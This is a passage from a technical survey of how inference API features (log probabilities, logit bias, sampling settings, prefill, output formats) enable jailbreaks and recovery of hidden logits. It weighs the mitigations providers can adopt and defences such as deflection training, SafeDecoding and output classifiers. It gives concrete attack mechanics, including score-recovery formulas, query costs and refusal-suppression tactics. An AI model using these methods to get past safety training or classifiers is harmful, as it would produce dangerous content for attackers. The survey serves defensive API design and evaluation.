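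Repeating the same request reveals few additional tokens. Hosted models return slightly different probabilities each time, so a token near the cutoff appears only sometimes, but *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* found that the number of different tokens seen over repeated queries stayed close to k.

A program that expects a value for every token has to fill in the missing ones. JULI gives every missing token the last listed log probability minus a fixed amount. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models for ratings from 0 to 5 as part of ordinary research. Some digits were missing from OpenAI's top 20, so it gave each of them the smallest value on the list. The table applies both rules to C, with 6 as an illustrative value for JULI's fixed amount.

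| Value used for C | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| True value | −4.585 | 1.02% |
| Last listed value minus 6 | −9.585 | 0.007% |
| Last listed value | −3.585 | 2.8% |

The rule from the ratings study gives C the highest value its rank allows, while JULI's rule makes C very unlikely. JULI's network would need to favour C over R by 9 instead of 4 to make them equally likely. JULI therefore chooses mostly among the listed tokens. It can still succeed if one of those tokens begins a compliant answer, which may explain why five tokens are often enough.

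### Bringing a hidden token into view

Logit bias can move a hidden token onto the list. If the API applies the bias before it computes the log probabilities it reports, the caller can then work out the token's original score. Adding a bias b to C changes every reported log probability, because the probabilities must still sum to one. But it changes the difference between C and R by exactly b, so

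z(R) − z(C) = log p′(R) − log p′(C) + b

where z is the original logit and p′ is the probability after the bias.

With a bias of 5, C's logit rises from 0 to 5 and C moves to the top of the list. The API now reports −0.503 for C and −1.503 for R. The difference is −1, and adding 5 gives the original gap of 4. R's log probability without the bias was −0.585, so C's was −4.585. One ordinary query and one biased query have recovered a value that the API never listed. (Carlini and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign for b, which doesn't fit their own definitions.)

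An API that lists five tokens can reveal four hidden ones per query, with R as the fifth for comparison. Limiting callers to smaller biases and shorter lists makes recovery harder but doesn't prevent it. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that returns only the top log probability and allows no bias except −1. Lowering C's logit by 1 frees a little probability for the other tokens, and R's log probability rises from −0.5847 to −0.5782. C's original probability is

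p(C) = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

where y and y′ are R's log probabilities before and after the change. This again gives about 1.02%. The method is fragile, however. If C had a probability of one in a million, R's log probability would change by less than one in a million, and rounding could hide the difference.

### Recovery from text alone

A caller can also recover scores when an API returns no log probabilities. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) sets the temperature to zero and uses a binary search on logit bias to find the gap between each token's score and that of the model's usual first choice.

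The number of queries for one position is the vocabulary size times the number of bits of precision, or 512,000 for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens at 16 bits. Carlini and colleagues needed fewer queries because they tested several tokens at once. The table shows their measurements, with the last column scaled to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| What the API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per token | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
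|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 log probabilities | Large bias, compared with the top token | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Top log probability | Bias of −1 | 6.1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Text only | Best method, several tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |
| Text only | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently calculated the same 25,000 calls for the first method. They estimated 800,000 calls for binary search to a precision of one millionth, but they appear to have used base-10 logarithms. Each step of a binary search halves the range, so the search would take about 27 steps per token, or 2.7 million calls in total.

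Without logit bias, a caller has to sample many answers and count how often a token appears. Estimating C's 1.02% probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 draws, compared with two queries when both logit bias and log probabilities are available. Counting is impractical for a token with a one-in-a-million probability.

Whether callers can use logit bias helps to reconcile two pieces of advice from Morris and colleagues. They suggest random sampling as a defence, because an attacker could easily reconstruct the probabilities from temperature-zero output, but their conclusion recommends a temperature of zero. The advice to sample randomly applies when callers can use logit bias. Without logit bias, a temperature of zero reveals only the most likely token.

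Knowing the exact gaps between logits doesn't reveal the logits themselves, since logits of 4 and 0 give the same probabilities as 14 and 10. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding can reveal them. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so adding the same bias to 4 and to 14 can round differently and change which token is chosen. In their setting, they recovered a pair of logits exactly from the chosen tokens alone, using at most 52 queries. The exact logits matter for copying a model but hardly for jailbreaks, because every attack in the access table depends only on differences between logits.

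### Why the full distribution can become cheaper

A model computes its logits by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, by a fixed matrix. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can therefore produce only a small fraction of all possible sets of logits. Once a caller has collected 4,096 sufficiently different full outputs, every later output is a weighted sum of those, so the caller can measure its values for about 4,096 tokens and calculate the rest.

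Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of calls needed for each new distribution from 25,000 to about 800. But the caller must first collect the 4,096 full outputs at 25,000 calls each, or about 102 million calls in total, which they priced at $512 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. At 100 calls per second, this would take 12 days, so a limit on the number of calls would be a bigger obstacle than the price. Someone only has to collect the outputs once and could then publish them for others to use, at least until the provider changed the model's final matrix.

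Weak-to-strong needs the full distribution at every position, so a single harmful answer of 500 tokens would still take 12.5 million calls directly, or 400,000 after the preparation. The attacker would also need prefill and two small models with the target's vocabulary. An attack that needs only C's score at the first position can get it in two calls if the reported log probabilities include the bias.

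Truncating the output distribution hinders some attacks more than others. Morris and colleagues used full distributions to recover hidden prompts, and recovered 27% of them exactly from the Llama-2-7B base model, but their method did poorly until it had almost the entire distribution. JULI, a jailbreak, can work with five tokens. A short list of tokens may therefore protect a system prompt from Morris and colleagues' method while leaving enough for a jailbreak.

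### What researchers have done through commercial APIs

Carlini and colleagues tested their recovery method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They found the size of the hidden state in all five for between $1 and $800 per model, and OpenAI confirmed the results. They also extracted the final matrix of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, up to a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs. They write in one passage that this extraction worked on all five models, but in the results table they mark it as not carried out on the other three, for which they estimate costs of up to $8,000.

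Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024. OpenAI's API returned one of several slightly different distributions at random, so they left two tokens unbiased in each query and used the difference between them to identify the distribution. With four possible distributions, this raises the estimated number of calls from 25,000 to 133,000. Their data suggested a hidden state of 4,600 to 4,650 numbers. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two, and attributed the excess to corrupted outputs. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the real figure, so neither paper confirms the guess.

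Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing, and report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. After OpenAI's change, the API in the example would still return −0.585 for R even after the caller added 5 to C, so the formula would no longer work. Binary search would still work, and Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on how slow it is.

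The serving software determines whether a bias affects the reported values. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* studied engines that computed log probabilities after any changes to the logits, an order that makes recovery easy. A company that runs an open model for customers may therefore have the weakness that OpenAI fixed.

The table separates what researchers have done through a commercial API from what they have shown only on their own machines.

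| Result | Where researchers showed it |
|---|---|
| LINT with the top 5 tokens | Three OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 |
| Random search with one log probability | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o |
| JULI with the top 5 log probabilities | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
| Recovery of hidden scores from bias and log probabilities | OpenAI models in early 2024, before the API changed |
| Recovery by binary search from text alone | A simulated API running Llama 2 |
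| Recovery of absolute logits from rounding | Controlled experiments |
| BEAST, weak-to-strong and emulated disalignment | Open-weight models |

The methods in the last three rows could in principle work on any hosted model that gives callers the necessary access. LINT and JULI, the two probability-correcting attacks that ran on hosted models, used the five tokens that the API returned and did not try to recover the rest.

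## What an inference API can withhold, and at what cost

A provider that runs a closed model can remove any of these features by rejecting the corresponding parameter. Removal protects the model only if callers can't get the same effect another way, and it usually takes something useful away from ordinary customers. The table shows this tradeoff for each feature.

| Feature withheld | Attacks it stops on that service | Attacks it leaves | Legitimate uses it ends |
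|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | JULI, LINT, random search | Prefill, logit bias, required formats, repeated sampling | Confidence scores, estimates of rare behaviour |
| Logit bias | Forcing or banning tokens by bias, recovery of hidden scores | Prefill, required formats, repeated sampling | Banning words, holding a classifier to its labels |
| Sampling settings | Raising C's probability with temperature or top-p | Repeated sampling and all the others | Repeatable output, control over variety |
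| Prefill | Writing C into the answer, and the usual route for JULI and LINT | Required formats, logit bias, repeated sampling | Steering layout, resuming a cut-off answer, some safety tests |
| Output formats | Fixed text in a format, forced answers in code | Prefill, logit bias, repeated sampling | Reliable records for other programs |

Removing these features does not stop a jailbreak prompt that already works, or a suffix that the attacker found on an open model. By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had withdrawn several of the features from their newest models. Their release notes do not describe the changes as defences against jailbreaks.

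### Log probabilities

A customer who sorts documents with a model often wants to know how confident the model is in each label. With log probabilities, the customer can get this from one call. Without them, the customer has to ask repeatedly and count how often each label comes back. Estimating a 70% probability with a standard error of 5 points takes about 84 answers, so a job of 10,000 documents grows to 840,000 calls. Evaluators who study rare behaviour lose more, because they need far more answers to estimate how often it occurs. When Google added log probabilities to Gemini on its cloud platform, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) promoted them as a way to build more reliable applications.

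OpenAI returns up to 20 log probabilities per position on some models and none on others. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave log probabilities, temperature and top-p out of any request with reasoning switched on. Callers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two never return log probabilities. The September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for Astra. The November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention log probabilities.

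Under this rule, callers can get log probabilities only from a model that answers without reasoning first. Reasoning gives some protection against forced openings, so the setting that still provides log probabilities is probably the easier one to attack.

An API can also behave differently from its documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one log probability per position, but requests for two failed with a server error. Another developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4, which suggests the error was a fault rather than a policy.

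Anthropic's API does not return log probabilities. *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Anthropic's guide for developers who reuse code written for OpenAI, lists the parameters that request log probabilities as ignored.

Google still lists log probability fields in the older interface on its cloud platform, but its newer Interactions API has none, as a developer called LossFunctionary pointed out in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. A reply on Google's forum called the omission "working as intended" and said that Google had streamlined the interface. The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that new agent features will come only to the newer interface.

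A provider can replace part of what customers lose. In October 2026 OpenAI released the Decisions API, which turns text and images into typed answers and accepts up to 400 questions per request. It covers routine classification, but a researcher can't tell from a typed answer alone how close the model came to giving a different one.

### Logit bias

Logit bias is probably the feature customers would miss least, provided the service also lets them specify an output format. A format that lists the permitted labels restricts a classifier to them just as well. Customers who use bias to keep a word out of open-ended text have no exact substitute, though they can check each answer and ask again if the word appears.

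A provider could also allow only small biases, such as those between −1 and 1. OpenAI says biases in that range change a token's likelihood, while −100 or 100 bans the token or forces its selection. In the R and C example, a caller limited to the smaller range could raise C by 1 and lower R by 1, which would narrow the refusal gap from 4 to 2 and raise the probability of C from 1.8% to 11.9%. With a gap of 12.7, the median that Li and Liu measured for Llama-3.2-1B, the same biases would produce C about once in 44,000 answers.

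This cap would end word bans, which need large negative values. An API could keep bans by capping only the bonuses, but callers could then still suppress the words that models use to refuse. Suppression alone often worked in the 2023 tests by Zhang, Guo and colleagues.

In 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log probabilities its API reports. Customers lost very little, and the change broke the fastest method of recovering hidden scores, but a caller can still use the bias to change the answer.

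Support for logit bias is less clear than support for the other features. mixaill76, a developer who publishes notes on OpenAI's interface, lists it among the parameters that reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject. OpenAI's list of parameters to remove for GPT-6 does not include it. Anthropic ignores the parameter.

### Sampling settings

Fixing the sampling settings removes only part of the risk, because callers can still send the same request repeatedly. In Beyer and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1, with 1,000 answers per request, fixing the temperature at 0.7 instead of 1 would have prevented only about a seventh of the successful attacks.

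A provider's choice of top-p can matter more for a particular request. One developer in the forum thread said some of OpenAI's models had accepted only a top-p of 0.98. At that setting, R's probability of 98.2% is just high enough to exclude C, so no number of tries would produce it. If R's probability were 97%, C could still be sampled.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show a gradual withdrawal of sampling settings. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 returned an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the same from its launch in June. In August, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library dropped the three settings. According to the compatibility guide, temperatures above 1 become 1 on recent models, and temperatures below 1 cause an error.

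Google deprecated the same three settings in July. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values instead of rejecting them. The developer Schmalbach pointed out in a blog post about the change that a request can therefore remain valid while losing a control the application relies on. Returning an error would be less convenient but safer, because an evaluator who asks for greedy decoding and misses the change would otherwise publish results obtained under the wrong settings.

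A one-sided limit that let callers choose any temperature from 0 to 1 would preserve more of the legitimate uses, including nearly repeatable output for tests and data extraction. When R is more likely than C, any temperature below 1 makes C even less likely. Allowing lower temperatures would help an attacker slightly when a prompt has already made C more likely than R. For example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of C from 60% to 69%.

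Providers also differ on how many answers one call can return. OpenAI's reference allows up to 128, Anthropic allows one, and the AI vendor EvoLink reports that Gemini 3 models no longer let callers choose the number. These limits hardly affect repeated sampling, because a caller can send separate requests. Getting 100 answers to a 50-token prompt that way means resending 4,950 input tokens, which costs about one cent at GPT-6 Sol's standard price.

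### Prefill

Withdrawing prefill protects against jailbreaks better than withdrawing the sampling settings. In the January 2026 comparison of 32 open-weight models, text agreeing to the request was far more effective at the start of the answer than at the end of the prompt, where a caller without prefill has to put it.

Removing prefill also takes away the step that JULI and LINT use to put their chosen token into a hosted model's answer. But a required output format can fix the text generated so far, much as a prefill does. A provider that removes prefill but still returns log probabilities and lets callers require any format may leave a slower route open.

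Anthropic ended prefill on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and made it an error on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. EvoLink reports that, under Google's July changes, the new Flash models reject a request whose last turn belongs to the model, which rules out ordinary prefill. The high success rates for prefill attacks on two Gemini 3 previews were therefore measured through an interface that Google's later models do not offer. OpenAI's own API already lacked prefill.

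Ordinary customers can mostly manage without prefilling, which lets them write the start of the model's answer. They can control layout with structured output settings, and if an answer reaches its length limit, they can ask the model to continue in a new message, though the two parts may not join as cleanly.

Prefill is harder for safety researchers to replace. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues started Claude Sonnet 4's responses with up to 500 tokens of harmful text to test how far into a response it could still refuse. Outsiders can't repeat that test through the ordinary API on a model that rejects prefill. Such a model may still be vulnerable to harmful openings, and attackers could exploit that if they stole the weights or if another interface let callers continue partial text. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June, but researchers can apply to keep using it through the company's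 External Researcher Access Program.

Anthropic's release notes give no reason for ending prefill, but its *Preserved thinking* explains a related restriction. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning as encrypted blocks, which the caller sends back with each new message. By editing the conversation before a block, a caller could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, and then train another model on it. To prevent this, the API now checks that nothing before the block has changed. The check began with accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, and covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

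Anthropic acknowledges that this affects legitimate software, such as programs that shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier turns. Developers can have the API discard the affected blocks, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning. The check is a limited defence against jailbreaks, because a conversation that an attacker invents from scratch contains no reasoning blocks to verify.

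### Output formats

Output formats are the hardest feature to withdraw, because many programs can't use an answer unless it fits a fixed structure. All three companies have kept some version of them. OpenAI accepts data schemas, and it also accepts grammars that the caller writes for the input to custom tools.

With Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic removed one way to force the form of a model's answer. Developers could previously require a model to call a tool, a program connected to it, instead of replying in text. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model also rejects forced tool calls but still supports structured outputs, so a caller can still require an answer in a set format.

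A provider can restrict the feature without removing it. Auditing schemas catches most harmful fixed text, but it can't catch a grammar that contains no harmful text and leaves no room for a refusal. Accepting data schemas but not caller-written grammars would block the published attack that required the output to be valid Python, but it would also take grammars away from developers who use them to produce database queries or program code. The provider could instead add a permitted refusal to every format, so that the mask always allows the model to refuse. Customers would then have to write software that handles both refusals and ordinary answers. OpenAI and Anthropic customers already need to do this, because both companies' responses have a separate place for refusals.

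### Weaker versions of log probabilities

A provider that wants to keep offering confidence scores can make them less precise. The effect depends on what it rounds. This table compares rounding the log probability to a whole number with rounding the probability to a whole percentage.

| True probability | Rounded log probability | Probability that it implies | Rounded percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
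| 98.2% (R) | 0 | 100% | 98% |
| 60% (a classifier's label) | −1 | 37% | 60% |
| 1.8% (C) | −4 | 1.8% | 2% |
| 0.0003% (C with a gap of 12.7) | −13 | 0.0002% | 0% |

Rounding the log probability ruins the classifier's score and still lets an attacker see roughly how far behind C is. Rounding to whole percentages keeps the classifier's score accurate but reports C as zero when it is below 0.5%, so a random search gets no signal until something else raises C above that level. A handwritten jailbreak prompt can sometimes do this, as Andriushchenko and colleagues showed when a short list hid their agreeing token. Rounding to whole percentages also removes the small values that evaluators of rare behaviour need. It fails as a defence if the caller can add a bias that affects the reported values, because a bias of 5 lifts C to 73%, where rounding hides very little.

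Shortening the list is less effective. JULI worked on Gemini with five values per position, and random search uses only one. A service could return a value only for the token it chose, but at temperature 1 it would still choose C in 1.8% of answers and report C's log probability. OpenAI's reference allows up to 128 answers per call, and C would appear at least once in 128 one-token answers 90% of the time.

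Adding random noise to log probabilities hurts customers more than attackers, who can repeat a query and average the results. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, an attacker who wants to detect an improvement of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 needs about 32 calls for each version of the prompt. The search then takes about 32 times as many calls, but it still works. A customer who classifies each document once gets the full error, which would often turn a 70% score into anything from 57% to 85%. Returning the same noise each time a caller repeats a query would stop simple averaging but leave the customer's error unchanged.

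Limits on volume work better against attacks that need many calls. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a forum thread about Google's outdated Gemini 1.5 models, one developer reached a daily cap on requests for log probabilities after three calls. A cap of 100 such requests a day would stretch one 500-token JULI answer over five days and the job of 10,000 documents over 100 days. But an attacker can divide the work among accounts, and Anthropic says campaigns to copy its models use thousands of fake accounts.

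Restricting calls that generate a single token would catch JULI, but also every classifier that replies with one label. Attackers could evade the rule by requesting longer answers and discarding all but the first token. If each call had to produce 50 tokens, a 500-token answer would use 25,000 output tokens, which would cost about 25 cents at GPT-6 Sol's price. The provider could instead monitor for a series of calls in which each prefill is the previous one plus one token, since ordinary customers have little reason to make such calls.

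### Access by approval, and models that anyone can download

Providers already give some customers more access than others. OpenAI reserves its Rosalind models for approved life-science organisations and has two levels of access for approved security teams. Google offers approved customers versions of Gemini 4 for defensive security work. These programmes grant access to particular models, but providers could use the same approval process to offer prefill or full log probabilities on a model that other customers use without those features.

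Giving approved accounts fuller access to model outputs would let outsiders test a model's refusals without giving every account the same access. But the provider would decide who may examine its product, and students and small groups may not have time to apply. Approved accounts would also be more valuable to steal, so the provider would need to monitor them more closely than ordinary ones.

Withholding features protects much less when anyone can download the model. Google began hosting DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 for its cloud customers in November 2026. A host like Google can refuse prefill or hide log probabilities, but an attacker with suitable hardware can run the same kind of model with every feature available. The host's choices mainly affect people who can't afford the hardware, and they can try another host. For example, DeepSeek's own API allowed prefill in the January 2026 tests.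 A host should also check whether the log probabilities it reports include the caller's logit bias.

### One service's choices

Suppose a company has trained a model and keeps the weights private. Its customers build chat applications, extract records from invoices, and label support messages, with a confidence score for each label. A few research groups want to study the model's refusals. The company could divide access like this.

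| Feature | Ordinary accounts | Approved researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | No | Yes |
| Logit bias | No | Yes, with log probabilities reported as if there were no bias |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Top-p | Fixed at 0.95 | Any value |
| Log probabilities | Whole percentages for labels only | 20 per position |
| Output formats | Audited data schemas with a permitted refusal | The same, plus grammars |

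Most customers keep what they need. The invoice software still gets valid records and can set the temperature to 0, and the sorting software still gets usable confidence scores. Developers who relied on word bans or on resuming an answer mid-sentence have to change their programs.

The label scores need one more precaution. If callers could write the whole prompt and choose the labels, they could send a harmful request, name R and C as the labels, and read their scores, 98% and 2%. The company places its own instructions around each text, asking the model to pick a label. The scores then measure the model's choice of label instead of how it would begin an answer to the request.

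In the R and C example, where 90% of answers that open with C are harmful, a prefill would have succeeded 90% of the time. Under the new rules, C never appears on a plain request, because R's probability alone exceeds the top-p limit of 0.95. But on a request where R's probability is only 90%, C keeps its 10%, and each answer has a 9% chance of being harmful. An attacker who asks 50 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The company can't prevent repeated requests without closing the service, so it has to make the model refuse more reliably or check answers before sending them.

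## Safety training and output checks as defences

Safety training and output checks can help where API restrictions fall short. Training changes the model's parameters, so it stays with an open-weight model when people download it, but a defence in the decoding software or a filter on the text works only on a server that the provider controls.

### Training a model to recover from a bad opening

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that each contained a harmful request, the first words of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The trained model withstood simple prefills and changes to the sampling settings, but it did much worse in later tests with stronger attacks.

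*Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training with the published code and data, then tested an attack that forces an agreeing opening and suppresses words associated with refusal throughout the answer. The attack succeeded on 92.6% of AdvBench requests with the original model and 59.4% with the retrained one. The training raises the probability of R after a bad opening, but suppression lowers it again at every position, so the attack cancels much of what the model learned.

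In tests by Wang and colleagues, the extra training gave no protection against JULI, which scored higher on the retrained model than on the ordinary one.

Huang and colleagues, who introduced the attack on sampling settings, proposed training on answers sampled under many different settings. In the R and C example, more answers begin with C, the harmful opening, at temperature 2 than at temperature 1, so training at temperature 2 gives more chances to correct it. With a refusal gap of 12.7, however, fewer than 2 in 1,000 answers would begin with C even at temperature 2. A caller who can write C into the answer would therefore reach text that this training had rarely covered.

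### Making harmful text less likely

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting a model to make the example text less probable. Zhao and colleagues applied 100 steps of it to Llama-2-13B-Chat, using 200 harmful instructions with their answers. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by less than one percentage point.

The paper's introduction reports a 20% reduction in attack success, but the effect depended on the attack. Success rates for attacks that change sampling settings fell by 20 to 40 points from between 90% and 96%, so these attacks still worked on at least half of the requests. The success rate for weak-to-strong fell by only 5 to 10 points from about 99%. This attack takes its correction from two small models that the defence never changed. If the training widens the large model's refusal gap by 2, the attacker can compensate by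 strengthening the correction.

Circuit Breakers, another training defence, disrupts the internal state that leads to harmful text instead of teaching the model to refuse. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it weakened JULI, especially when the attack had access to only five log probabilities. It did not weaken emulated disalignment, which generates text from the undefended base model. Attackers can therefore bypass the defence if the developer also releases the base model.

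### Training a model to change the subject

Refusals are easy to suppress because they use a limited set of words. Rachidy and colleagues therefore trained models to give a harmless answer on a related subject instead of refusing. For example, a model asked how to steal from a museum explains how museums protect their collections.

They started with 100 harmful instructions and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as a harmless question on the same topic. A Mistral model then answered both versions, beginning with each of 34 agreeing phrases. This produced 3,400 pairs in which the harmless and the harmful answer open with the same words. Training minimises

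L = −log σ( β log π(y⁺) − β log π(y⁻) ) − λ log π(y⁺)

where π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the probabilities that the model gives the harmless and the harmful answer to the harmful request, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and λ are weights. The first term makes the harmless answer more probable than the harmful one. The second makes the harmless answer more probable in absolute terms.

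Both answers begin with C, so the training concentrates on what follows C. It lowers the probability of a harmful continuation, and a prefill or a mask on the first token does not change that probability. The table shows the share of 520 AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack combines a forced opening with suppressed refusals, and is the same one Rachidy and colleagues used on the recovery-trained model.

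| Model | Original, plain request | Original, attacked | Trained to deflect, plain request | Trained to deflect, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 92.6% | 1.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.2% | 89.3% | 0% | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.2% | 94.7% | 0.4% | 13.1% |

A judge that reads the answer is essential here, because deflections contain no refusal and phrase matching would count every one as a successful attack.

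The result depends on the training method as well as the data. When Rachidy and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on the same pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, a more common method, the attack still succeeded on 72.6% of requests. This is likely because Direct Preference Optimization rewards only the difference between the two answers, which a model can increase by making both less probable. The second term in the formula above prevents that.

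Performance on ordinary tasks declined little in the tests. On four benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics, no score fell by more than about two points, and some rose. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so changes of this size could be due to chance. None of the benchmarks focused on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as a locksmith's question about locks, which a model trained to deflect seems most likely to dodge.

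The attack was also fixed, and its opening resembled the 34 phrases in the training data. Nobody has reported how the trained models respond to the weak-to-strong or JULI attacks, or to a caller who samples many answers and keeps the most harmful.

### Correcting the probabilities on the server

SafeDecoding (Xu et al., 2024) pushes a model towards refusing, using arithmetic much like that of the weak-to-strong attack. It has a training phase and a decoding phase.

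First, the developer makes a more cautious copy of the model, called the expert. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests, had the original model respond to them, and used GPT-4 to keep only the refusals. They then trained the expert on these.

Both models then run on each user's prompt. The software goes down their lists of most likely tokens until the two lists have at least five tokens in common, and discards every token that is not on both. It gives each remaining token x the value

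P(x) = p(x) + α × [p′(x) − p(x)]

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α sets the strength. Finally it rescales the values to sum to one and picks a token. With α = 1, the result is the expert's own probabilities, and a larger α goes past them.

Suppose a jailbreak prompt has raised C to 98.2% in the original model, while the expert still gives R 98.2%. With the paper's setting of α = 3, R gets 0.018 + 3 × 0.964 = 2.91 and C gets 0.982 − 3 × 0.964 = −1.91. A probability can't be negative, so the software has to set C's value to zero or nearly zero, and the answer begins with R. On a harmless request the two models mostly agree, so the correction changes little.

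Xu and colleagues corrected only the first two tokens, which kept the extra time to 3–7%. On Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, the success rates of six prompt attacks fell from 40–100% to 0–9%. These rates came from phrase matching, but GPT-4's harmfulness ratings fell too, from at least 3.6 out of 5 to below 1.5. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions, dropped by 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2.

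Correcting two tokens leaves the rest of the answer open to attack, as the evidence on shallow safety training would suggest. In 31 of 250 responses (12%), the model first refused and then complied. That share is not negligible, although Xu and colleagues call such cases rare. Phrase matching would count these answers as refusals.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding*, corrected every token without training a second model. Their software computes one set of logits from the prompt and the answer so far, and another from the answer alone. It then mixes them:

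L = (1 − c) × L(prompt and answer) + c × L(answer alone)

The weight c lies between 0 and 1, and rises when the prompt leaves many more plausible next tokens than the answer alone does. Liu and colleagues treat that as a sign that agreeing and refusing tokens are competing. For example, a jailbreak prompt might give C a logit of 4 and R a logit of 0, while the answer alone gives the reverse. If c is 0.75, the mixture gives C a logit of 1 and R a logit of 3, which lowers C's probability from 98.2% to 11.9%.

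The method added 4% to generation time. Four of the five models refused harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset about as often as before, but Guanaco-7B's refusal rate rose from 2% to 8%. The method is suited to defending against attacks in the prompt, because one of its two calculations leaves out the prompt, and therefore the attack with it. A prefill is part of the answer, so it would remain in both calculations.

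### Adjusting the prompt until the answer passes a check

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, use a newer method that slightly changes the prompt's embeddings but not its words. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model converts each token into before processing it.

The model first answers normally, and OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm. If the highest score is 0.1 or more, the software makes several random changes to the embeddings, generates an answer for each, and scores them. It combines the results into an estimate of the direction in which harm increases:

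g = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ (Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ ] × Uᵢ

where X is the set of embeddings, Φ is the highest harm score of the resulting answer, Uᵢ is one of N random changes, and μ is their size. It then moves the embeddings the opposite way and repeats, up to ten times, until the score drops below 0.1.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested five open models on 2,000 harmful requests with jailbreak-style framing from the WildJailbreak benchmark. The number of flagged answers fell from 165 to 0 for Qwen3-14B and from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3 1B. They conclude that the method builds on a model's existing safety training and can't replace it.

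The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the same moderation service guided the search, determined when it stopped and judged the result. Every successful search therefore ended in an answer that the service accepted, and a different judge might have flagged some of these answers. The adjustment also took between 8 and 29 seconds per prompt on average, which is a long wait for a chat user. A provider with a moderation score could instead block the answer immediately, but the user would then get no answer.

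All three methods depend on software that runs alongside the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can bypass them by using the ordinary decoding loop, without retraining the model or even knowing the defences exist. Callers of a hosted service can't remove them, but a provider that offers prefill should check where the defence begins. If SafeDecoding corrects only the first two tokens after a long harmful prefill, its expert model may already predict the same continuation as the original model.

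### Classifiers that read the answer

A classifier that checks the output text can catch a harmful paragraph whether the model sampled it at a high temperature, continued a prefill or followed a required format. This makes output checks the most general defence against attacks on decoding, provided that the caller can't switch them off.

Several companies already use output checks. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that classifiers have been able to stop an answer in progress since the Claude 4 models. With Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic announced classifiers that run on the request and again while the model responds. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six current models with such classifiers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's moderation service lets developers check text themselves and decide whether to block it.

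In the earlier example, each answer to the request had a 9% chance of being harmful, so 50 tries almost always succeeded. If a classifier independently stops 95% of harmful answers, the same 50 tries succeed only 20% of the time. The classifier also flags about four answers, which the provider could use as grounds to suspend the account. Repetition will work much better if one style of answer reliably gets past the classifier.

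When an API streams text as the model writes it, the caller has already received any text written before the classifier stopped the answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard this partial output, but an attacker would keep it. Holding back the whole answer until the check finishes prevents this leak but delays the response.

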